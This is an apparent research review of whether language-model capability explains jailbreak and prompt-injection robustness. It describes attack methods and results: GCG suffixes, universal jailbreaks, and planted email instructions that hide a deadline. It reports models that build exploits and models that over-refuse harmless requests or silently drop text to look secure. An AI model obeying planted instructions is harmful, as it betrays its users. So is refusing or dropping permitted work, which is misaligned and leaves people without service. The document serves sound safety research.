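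An analyst who adjusts for capability might conclude that it explains most of the agreement between the two safety scores, even if it has no effect on safety. In a hypothetical case, safety training correlates with each score at 0.80 and is their only common cause. It also correlates with capability at 0.90, because developers improved both over the same years. The safety scores then correlate with each other at 0.64 and with capability at 0.72. Adjusting for capability cuts the 0.64 to 0.25, although safety training produced all of the agreement.

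Knowing what developers changed is more useful here than another statistical adjustment for capability. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of malicious request, in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one. The later system may well have been more capable too, but AISI, which works with the companies, attributes such progress to added safety training, monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. Some of the improvement therefore came from system-level safeguards. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, so the gain may not extend to cyber requests.

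Release date alone is also a poor explanation. AISI found that some very recent systems fell to basic public jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that robustness in the 2025 competition improved little with release date, even as capability rose.

### Within a family and between families

Capability can predict safety within every family and still not help in choosing between families. Suppose one family's three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a capability test and resist 66%, 72% and 78% of attacks. A second family's models score 80, 90 and 100 but resist 62%, 68% and 74%, because their developer did less safety work. The correlation is 1 within each family but 0 across all six models. A customer would get better attack resistance by moving to a more capable model in the same family, but not by switching to the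 more capable family.

Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance varied by developer. It was positive for models from Anthropic (0.67), OpenAI (0.64) and Alibaba's Qwen team (0.80), but −0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral. The sample included only four models from each of those last three, and four models ranked at random would give −0.40 or lower 9 times in 24, so the negative results may be due to chance.

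The differences between developers were larger. Among seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for about 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance that remained after adjusting for capability. This fits the view that training recipes matter, although developers also differ in many other ways.

### Changing size while keeping the training the same

Experiments can avoid some of this confusion by comparing models of different sizes trained the same way. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) with Pythia, a family of research models all trained on the same public dataset. They trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to classify text. They then attacked each one with GCG, which searches for a short string that changes the model's answer when added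 to the prompt.

Without safety training, the benefit of size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they sorted spam from ordinary email, the attack succeeded more often after one 50-fold increase in size. Size made no clear difference when they compared the lengths of two words.

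Size helped more consistently in models with safety training. Howe and colleagues also tested the safety-trained Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests, and each larger model resisted GCG better than the one before. They think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, and their training experiments support that explanation. Adding attacked examples to the training data cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given rate.

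But training against strings at the end of a prompt gave only limited protection against strings elsewhere. Large models also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, while small models improved less, and no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. If moving the string can defeat the defence, there is little reason to expect that capability alone will make refusal training work against instructions hidden in an email. However, most of these models were classifiers, and large chat models may generalise better.

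Studies of prompt injection give even less support to the view that capability explains robustness. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models without special defences and found that the most capable had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. Training against injection lowered the rate for all three. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results and found that larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tended to be easier to manipulate. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the attack success rate was 47.0% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% for one twice that size. It was 27.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that did equally well on the ordinary task, so size could not explain the difference between the families.

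A larger model may be more vulnerable because it understands the attack. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average jailbreak success (0.11). For AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable prompts, the correlation was 0.44, so larger models tended to do worse.

Giving a model more time to reason is another way to make it more capable. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning generally improved resistance to injection but did little to improve refusal of harmful requests.

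### What is left of the view

Capability probably affects robustness, but mainly by determining how much a model gains from safety training. This would explain why size consistently helped the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models but helped the Pythia models, which had no safety training, only on some tasks. A family could also improve on both tests as its models grow, if its developer trains against both kinds of attack. Without training against injection, a stronger model may follow the planted instructions more competently.

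Capability is a weak explanation for why some families do well on both tests and others badly. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than American ones, although they had nearly caught up in science and mathematics. They were further behind on hacking challenges, but capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness elsewhere, so it is unlikely to account for most of the large gap in jailbreaking.

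## The view that safety benchmarks measure several separate abilities

Capability explains less than half of the differences in robustness, and the rest could come from one safety trait or from several. In 2026 several research groups tested this with statistical methods from psychology, and most found more than one trait. They also found that a high refusal score partly reflects a tendency to refuse anything that looks risky, including harmless requests.

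### Treating models as exam candidates

The largest of these studies is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026). Item response theory is a set of statistical models for analysing exams. A plain exam mark counts every question equally, whereas item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Here the candidates are language models, the questions are benchmark prompts, and a correct answer is whatever response the benchmark rewards. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model gives the rewarded response is

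P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

θ is the model's ability. The prompt's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding correctly. The prompt's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability near *b*.

Suppose a disguised request for a keylogger has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. For a model with an ability of 1.5, a(θ − b) is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probability of a refusal is 0.73. For a model with an ability of 0.5, the probability is 0.27. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the responses would be much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

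Ability estimates can distinguish models whose raw scores are nearly the same. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one set of harmful requests, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the difficulty and discrimination of test items depend on which models are tested. The term "ability" can also mislead, because it means only a tendency to give the rewarded response.

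### From eight benchmarks to three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability scores. For the factor analysis, they kept the 134 models with a valid grade on every retained prompt.

Factor analysis identifies a small number of latent factors that could have produced the correlations between the eight columns of scores. A benchmark's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. If no set of loadings reproduces the observed correlations even approximately, the analyst adds another factor.

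One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability scores and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 (this measure of misfit should be below about 0.06). Two factors explained 69%, but their CFI was 0.88 (this measure of fit should be above 0.95). Three factors explained 77% and had a CFI of 0.97, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

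| Benchmark | What it rewards | What grades the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
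| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Safe handling of health questions | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, so models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated, at 0.01. Two individual benchmarks, AHB and TruthfulQA, correlate at −0.56, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

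### Robustness and readiness to refuse

Part of what looks like robustness on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is a readiness to refuse. Both benchmarks correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, where a higher score means answering more harmless requests, so the models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones. The 0.89 correlation this study found between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is therefore weaker evidence of a common safety trait than it looks, although copied prompts are unlikely to explain it.

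An average of several safety scores can hide this. The suite has five benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and only one that penalises over-refusal. Take a careful model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones, and compare it with a model that refuses everything:

| | Careful model | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of five refusal benchmarks | 80% | 100% |
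| Score on one over-refusal benchmark | 90% | 0% |
| Average of the six scores | 81.7% | 83.3% |

The useless model wins. If the average gave equal weight to harmful and harmless requests, the careful model would win by 85% to 50%.

Averaging correlations can also cancel out a real pattern. The pairwise correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard are 0.89, −0.67 and −0.77, which average −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a higher score on all three means more refusal, raises the average to 0.78. With that change, the three benchmarks measure strictness consistently, but a stricter model isn't necessarily safer to use.

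Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found a similar problem in a leaderboard that averaged nine safety tests. Seven measured refusal of harmful prompts, and two checked whether the model's output contained harmful language. The nine-test average had almost no relation to how models ranked on newly written harmful prompts (a rank correlation of −0.016), while the average of the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.670.

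### Is the trade-off real?

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had already found the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones when they introduced the over-refusal test in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. Across 32 models from eight families, refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude models were the safest but over-refused the most, while Mistral models accepted most prompts of both kinds.

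The way Cui and colleagues built the test may have exaggerated the trade-off. The hard set, which later studies also used, contains prompts that several leading models had already refused. The harmful prompts came from the same rewriting process as the harmless ones, so the two sets probably sound more alike than real malicious and innocent requests do. A model would have to understand intent very well to tell them apart.

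*SSP-Bench* gives a partial check, since its harmless prompts came from Wikipedia topics and its harmful ones from records of real AI incidents. Among the 14 models whose scores Deniz and colleagues list, the rank correlation between handling harmful requests safely and refusing harmless ones is still about 0.79. But some models largely avoid the trade-off. Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful requests safely but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones, while Claude 4.5 handled 93.2% of the harmful requests safely and answered 96.8% of the harmless ones.

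*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of 21 smaller open-weight models, seems to contradict the trade-off. It found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and giving harmful answers, and concluded that refusal rates are a poor indicator of safety. However, this result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the study's OR-Bench results is about −0.38, which suggests a trade-off, though with so few models it could be due to chance.

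Their harmful-answer rates are also noisy. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly on which models over-refused (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on which gave harmful answers (0.36). Such noise pulls correlations towards zero. The study is more convincing as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, since Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones.

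Experiments on models' internal activity help explain why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts so often go together. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), researchers found a pattern of activity associated with safety refusals in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, then removed it. Refusals of harmless prompts and of harmful prompts like those in SORRY-Bench both fell almost to zero. The models still refused 30 to 50% of the time in some categories unrelated to safety, such as questions that lacked necessary information. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing one pattern nearly eliminated both kinds of safety refusal.

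Refusal strictness is therefore probably a real property of models rather than an artefact of the benchmarks. But it is a weaker reason to prefer a model than its name suggests, because a model can become stricter either by recognising more malicious requests or by lowering its threshold for refusing suspicious ones. Both raise its score on a refusal benchmark, although the second also makes it turn away people who defend computer systems.

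*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology prompts with different levels of risk. It recommends reporting how well a model distinguishes between those levels as well as how often it refuses. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Grok 4.20 rarely refused harmless prompts but refused more as the risk rose, so its pattern of refusals resembled that of the much stricter Claude models.

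### How secure are the three factors?

There is strong evidence for more than one factor, but not for exactly three. A common method keeps only factors larger than those that appear in random data. One version of this method gave three factors, and another gave two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also analysed the individual responses instead of the eight ability scores. Going from one dimension to two greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, and adding a third improved them further by about half as much. BIC, a criterion that penalises complexity, favoured two. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly decide between two and three dimensions.

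The factors called truthfulness and contextual harm also rest on only two benchmarks each, and the pairings are odd. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both contain plainly harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the same factor as HarmBench. The groupings may reflect how the benchmarks are graded rather than separate abilities. Only the four benchmarks on the refusal factor are graded by language models, and only the two on the contextual-harm factor are graded by searching for set phrases. Since phrase matching favours models that refuse in stock words, those two benchmarks could correlate even if they measured different things.

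Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together. Grading every answer with the same set of judges would show whether the explanation is right. If the contextual-harm factor then disappeared, AdvBench would probably load on the refusal factor with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

Grading errors are less likely to explain the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A judge that mistook one model's cautious answers for refusals would raise that model's HarmBench score and lower its OR-Bench score, which could create some negative correlation. But the judges in the study of open-weight models agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that refusals of harmless prompts are easy to identify.

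The factor analysis does not adjust for models from the same family. The 192 models come from 36 developers, but Alibaba made 36 of the models, Mistral made 19 and OpenAI made 17. Some models from other developers are adaptations of Llama, including versions of Nous Research's Hermes and NVIDIA's Nemotron.

The formula for effective sample size shows how much this matters. When families differ in size, the family size *m* becomes an average that gives larger families more weight, which here is about 14.7. With the same assumed within-family correlation as before (0.8 on each benchmark, so 0.64 for a correlation between two),

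effective number = 192 / (1 + 13.7 × 0.64) ≈ 20.

If the 134 models in the factor analysis have a similar mix of developers, they provide about as much information as 19 independent models. With 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench runs from about 0.73 to 0.96. The interval for the correlation of −0.7 with answering harmless requests runs from −0.88 to −0.36, so both intervals exclude zero.

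The correlation of 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness is much less certain, since the true value could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.46. The third factor is also more doubtful, because it would have to be larger than the factors that appear by chance in random data, and those are larger when there are fewer independent models.

### The audit of HELM Safety

An average of several benchmarks may mix different traits, but a single benchmark might still measure just one. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether any test in HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, measured a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five datasets were candidates, but the 81 models passed 92 to 94% of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. That left only HarmBench, which had a pass rate of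 67%.

HarmBench has three types of item. Standard items are direct harmful requests, contextual items place a harmful request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask the model to reproduce protected text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different statistical models predicted them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better.

A model with a separate ability for each type of item predicted responses better than the best one-dimensional model, with a log-loss of 0.258 compared with 0.322. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 77% and 72% for the true response. The one-dimensional two-parameter model did far worse, at 0.470, probably because it was fitted poorly, since an even simpler one-dimensional model reached 0.330. Using the 0.470 result therefore exaggerates the evidence against a single trait.

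Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with recognising harm. The standard and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates at only 0.451 with the standard ability and 0.603 with the contextual one. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and refitted the models, two dimensions still predicted better than one in all five trials, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 75% to 76%. HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests therefore come close to measuring a single trait, although its total score mixes more than one.

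Other evidence supports a broad refusal trait. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed responses to 3,150 harmful prompts covering 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. The largest factor was 7.37 times the size of the next, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat a test as one-dimensional. On a second benchmark the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline. Their sample of 61 also contains only 16 distinct models, from five families, because it includes the same models at up to four settings of randomness.

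The part of the HELM Safety audit most relevant to cyber refusal compares OpenAI and Anthropic models. Stewart and colleagues matched models on estimated ability and looked for items that one company's models still passed more often. They found 13 such items when they matched on the single HarmBench score, but only one when they matched within each type of item. When they matched within each subject, differences remained mainly in cybercrime, where 2 of the 67 items differed under their main test and 4 under a second test.

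OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have made different choices about particular cyber requests, even where their models are about equally strict on cybercrime overall. The evidence is thin because it comes from only a few items and 32 models from two developers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that clustering by developer may also have inflated the number of differences they found with the single score.

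### What this implies for prompt injection

None of these studies included a prompt-injection benchmark. The eight-benchmark suite also had no cyber-specific test, and the only cyber items in the HELM Safety audit were HarmBench's 67 cybercrime items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that a model could resist direct harmful requests yet be vulnerable to prompt injection, but they did not test this. A factor analysis can reveal only traits that its benchmarks measure, so the lack of an injection factor is not evidence that injection resistance is part of the same trait as refusal.

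The privacy test in *SSP-Bench* comes closest, because its prompts also lack any obvious sign of harm. The model must summarise, rewrite or answer questions about documents that contain personal details, and it passes if it leaves those details out. GPT-120B had the best score on harmful requests (99.4%) but came tenth of 14 on privacy (33.1%). GPT-4o came twelfth on harmful requests and fourth on privacy.

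Results also varied with the wording of the task. GPT-5 never revealed personal details when the prompt looked like a database query, but did so 93.4% of the time when asked to put a record in its own words. Rewriting a record that the user supplied may not be a leak. Still, the results show that a strong tendency to refuse openly harmful requests does not necessarily help when a request looks ordinary, as planted instructions often do.

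Strict refusal could also raise an agent's injection scores simply because the agent does less. An agent that refuses to do anything never carries out a planted instruction, so its attack success rate is zero. A less extreme agent might stop work whenever an email contained suspicious wording. It would look robust to injection and strict on refusal tests, but it would leave the user's task unfinished. An injection benchmark can detect this only if it also measures how often the agent finishes the user's task.

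Testing for a trait that spans refusal and injection resistance would require a factor analysis with at least two or three benchmarks of each kind, and preferably more, because a factor based on a single benchmark cannot be distinguished from that benchmark's quirks. Researchers would also need over-refusal scores and task-completion rates for the same models. If models that resisted injection also tended to refuse harmless requests, the common factor would be mere caution. A family's refusal record would be a better guide to how its agents handle an email containing malicious instructions if injection resistance instead correlated with the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

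## Whether refusal and injection resistance come apart in the same model

Until someone runs that factor analysis, the best evidence on whether refusal and injection resistance are separate abilities comes from individual models. Government testers have scored a few models on both, and researchers have trained others to resist injection without training them on harmful requests.

### Judging content and judging source

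Refusing well depends on assessing what is being requested, whereas a model resists injection by identifying where an instruction came from and whether that source is authorized to give it.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a marketing email tells an assistant to mark a deadline message as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent emails. Marking a message as read is an ordinary task that the assistant should do if the user asks, so training a model to refuse malware requests would not make this instruction look wrong. But obeying it could make the user miss the deadline. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions related to what the agent was already doing.

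The right response depends on both the content and the source:

| Instruction | From the user | From a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a message as read | Obey | Ignore: only the source is wrong |
| Install spyware on a colleague's laptop | Refuse: only the content is wrong | Ignore: either judgement is enough |

Injection tests could make refusal and injection resistance look more alike than they are. Many include openly harmful tasks, such as running malware, and a model could pass those by recognising the harm even if it could not tell an instruction in an email from one given by its user. Suppose half the tasks in a test are openly harmful, and a model refuses 90% of those but obeys every harmless-looking one. Its attack success rate is 55%, compared with 100% for a model that obeys everything. Refusal training would have nearly halved the rate without making the model any better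 at telling where instructions come from.

Some commercial models resist injections much better in some tests than in others. In *Meta-SecAlign*'s tests, GPT-5 followed 0.2% of the injections in AgentDojo, an agent test, but 52.6% of those in SEP, a text-only test in which the planted instructions are small, harmless tasks. Gemini 3 Pro followed 2.3% and 74.6%, respectively. The gap would make sense if the models resist injections by recognizing harmful instructions, or if they were trained to resist injections mainly in agent tasks. Neither explains why GPT-5 followed only 1.0% of the injections in AlpacaFarm, another text-only test, so injection resistance may itself involve more than one ability.

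### Teaching a model to rank its sources

The main method for teaching models to judge sources is instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared a language model to an operating system that gives every program full access to the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and Wallace and colleagues proposed that a model should likewise follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels, reports that the original method used synthetic examples of conflicts to teach GPT-3.5 three levels. The system message ranked first, the user second, and tool output, including emails and web pages, last.

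Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current version of the rule precisely. It has a fourth level, for the application's developer, between the system and the user. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the *i*-th source, counting down from the most privileged. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

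Each source of instructions can narrow the range of responses allowed by the sources above it, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave no acceptable response. If the system message prohibits revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

In the email case, this rule blocks only one of the two instructions. The user wants to hear about every urgent message, so the instruction to leave one out conflicts with the request. But an assistant could report the deadline and also mark the message as read without contradicting anything the user said, so the rule, taken literally, allows the second instruction. Blocking it requires a further principle that the text of an email is material to work on and that instructions in it have no authority.

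*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on the method, trains for something close to that principle. Chen and colleagues distinguish goals, which are what to accomplish, from constraints, which restrict how. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples in which two goals conflict, so they made 9,544. In one, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's instruction is to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. The correct response is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. The model learns to treat the privileged instruction as a function and the other as its input.

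A model's score is its performance when instructions conflict divided by its performance on the same task without a conflict. A model that completes 90% of tasks normally and 45% under conflict scores 50%. Training raised the average score by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, including on tests with instructions planted in tool results. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than two points.

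This is good evidence that a model can get better at judging sources without learning anything about harm, since a puzzle about capital letters has no harmful content. Chen and colleagues ran no refusal benchmark, so their results don't show whether refusal changed. They also didn't test attacks adapted to the trained models, and fixed attacks have made other defences look stronger than they were.

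### A case where one kind of training improved both

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the two abilities to correlate. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) notes that jailbreaks and prompt injections can both count as failures of the instruction hierarchy. If the system message forbids help with cyberattacks, a user who asks for ransomware is a less privileged source trying to override a more privileged one, like the marketing email.

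Guo and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-5-Mini. They trained it to follow simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or not revealing a PIN, while another model wrote messages designed to make it break those rules. A short program checked each response. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training because a program cannot reliably grade them.

The trained model resisted every attack in an internal injection test, up from 44%, and its score on CyberSecEval 2 rose from 88% to 91%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe responses to sensitive conversations also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The strongest evidence here for a general trait is that refusal and injection resistance improved together, although most of the training tasks were about neither.

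However, the improvement in refusal depended on stating the policy in the system message. A typical refusal benchmark sends only the harmful request, so a model with this skill would have no higher-ranking rule to follow unless its developer had trained one in. The safety test also covered many kinds of prohibited content, such as harassment and personal data, so the improvement may be smaller for cyber requests. The internal injection test used a fixed set of attacks. When paid testers could keep revising their attacks on the training rules, they still broke 11.7% of the tasks, down from 36.2%.

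The two scores can also rise together because a model has become more cautious and much less useful. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues left out the training examples that penalised needless refusals. The average hierarchy score rose from 94.1% to 95.7% and the safety score from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Anyone comparing the models on only the first two scores would have picked the less helpful one.

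### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI published its assessment in July, covering hijacking, malicious cyber requests and cyber work as an agent. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills.

CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. It tested them with four attacker goals and three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents). For each model and each combination of goal and hiding place, it chose the best attack on one set of examples and measured that attack's success rate on another. In the adaptive tests, which used one goal and one hiding place, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

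GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective public jailbreak, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing exploits as an agent. Each task included a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that fixes it. The model had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

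Most of these results followed the same pattern, as they would if robustness were a general trait. GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese open-weight models on hijacking, jailbreaks and biology, but worse than US models on adaptive hijacking and biology. The exploit tasks are the exception, but they show a difference between two kinds of refusal rather than between refusal and injection resistance. All 30 cyber requests stated a malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks did not. CAISI concluded that the safeguards fail to stop offensive work when nothing in the request is overtly malicious.

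It is also debatable whether a model should refuse the exploit tasks. Security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that helps may be following a permissive policy rather than failing to recognise harm. With only ten tasks, a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none about 6% of the time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the same gap as GLM-5.2. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole 32-step attack. The assessment reported no refusal benchmark or hijacking test, so it cannot show whether Kimi K3 also has GLM-5.2's strengths.

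CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards on but ran the Chinese models without any, as someone hosting them would. The results are a fair guide to what each product allows, but some of the US models' advantage may come from filters rather than training. The comparison among open-weight models is better evidence about the effects of training.

### Training against injection alone

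If refusal and injection resistance are separate, training for one should be able to raise it and leave the other where it was. SecAlign, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to a test of this. One of its training examples asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give the recipe and ignore the question. *Meta-SecAlign*, the improved version, uses the model's own answers to the two questions as the good and bad examples, *g* and *b*. For the combined prompt *x*, training minimises

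L = −log σ(β[log(P(g | x) / P₀(g | x)) − log(P(b | x) / P₀(b | x))]),

where P is a probability under the model in training, P₀ is the same probability before training, and β sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the original model. The loss falls when the recipe becomes more likely relative to the answer about yoga.

The instructions planted in the training data are harmless, so the model learns to ignore them because of where they appear. The training worked well against fixed attacks. For Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. It worked less well against GCG, an automated attack that searches for effective strings, whose success rate fell from 98.1% to 47.1%.

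The effect of *Meta-SecAlign*'s training on refusal is unknown. The paper evaluates models on eight measures of usefulness and six injection benchmarks, and it excludes attacks by malicious users because its method cannot prevent them. The training does not teach a model to refuse ransomware requests more often, so its refusal score would probably stay about the same. Anyone could check this by testing the defended models, whose weights are public.

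SecAlign-70B was also among the weaker entries in the 2026 Arena, where attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues collected 217 successful attacks against SecAlign-70B and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign-70B could not be used in the computer-use scenarios. Attackers' success rate against SecAlign-70B also rose partway through, perhaps because they found a strategy that worked and reused it.

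The specially trained model may still have been harder to break than Llama 3.3 70B, the model it came from. Gray Swan reported that Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate in the 2025 contest, 6.49%. But that contest used different scenarios and also allowed direct attacks, so the difference between the two models' results can't be attributed to the training alone. The training evidently did not make the model as hard to break as Claude, whose developer had worked on many kinds of safety.

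### Models that look secure because they drop the text

A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of ability. The original SecAlign training always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's own request. *Meta-SecAlign* found that a Llama 3.3 70B model trained this way had an attack success rate of zero but completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the same model without this training. Putting half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data largely solved the problem.

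Checking whether the agent finishes its task would expose that failure but could miss a subtler one. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants product reviews translated into Spanish. One review contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A hijacked model writes only that the product is terrible, while a model working correctly translates the sentence along with everything else. A model might also leave the sentence out, which an ordinary injection test counts as secure even though part of the translation is missing.

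SecFid measures security as the share of planted instructions that a model doesn't execute, and fidelity as the share of planted text that it doesn't drop. Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity. With SecAlign, its security score rose to 99.3% and its fidelity score fell to 71.0%.

Those figures don't mean that SecAlign works mainly by deleting text. The share of responses that pass both the security and fidelity tests must be at least the sum of the two scores minus 100%, and at most the lower score. That share is 44 to 48% for the original Llama model and 70 to 71% with SecAlign. Hermon and colleagues also followed 574 attacks that had hijacked a smaller Llama model. With SecAlign, the model processed the text correctly in 54% of these cases and dropped it in 37%. Another defence, Defensive Tokens, had nearly the same security score but dropped the text in 60% of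 cases.

Counting fidelity also affects how model families rank. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best security score of the models without an added defence, 85.2%, but the worst fidelity score, 67.7%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.4% on security and 90.4% on fidelity. By the same calculation, Opus passed both tests on 53 to 68% of the examples and Gemini on 54 to 63%. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which model did better on both tests, despite Claude's clear lead on security. The planted text in SecFid is always something the task needs, so dropping it does more harm than it would in many real emails. A company whose agent makes payments might reasonably prefer a model that drops suspicious sentences, but a translation service would not.

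Hermon and colleagues also trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing the text over ignoring it. On a type of editing task not used in training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed above 98%. The trade-off between fidelity and security thus results at least partly from what developers reward, much like the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

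### What caution costs people who defend computers

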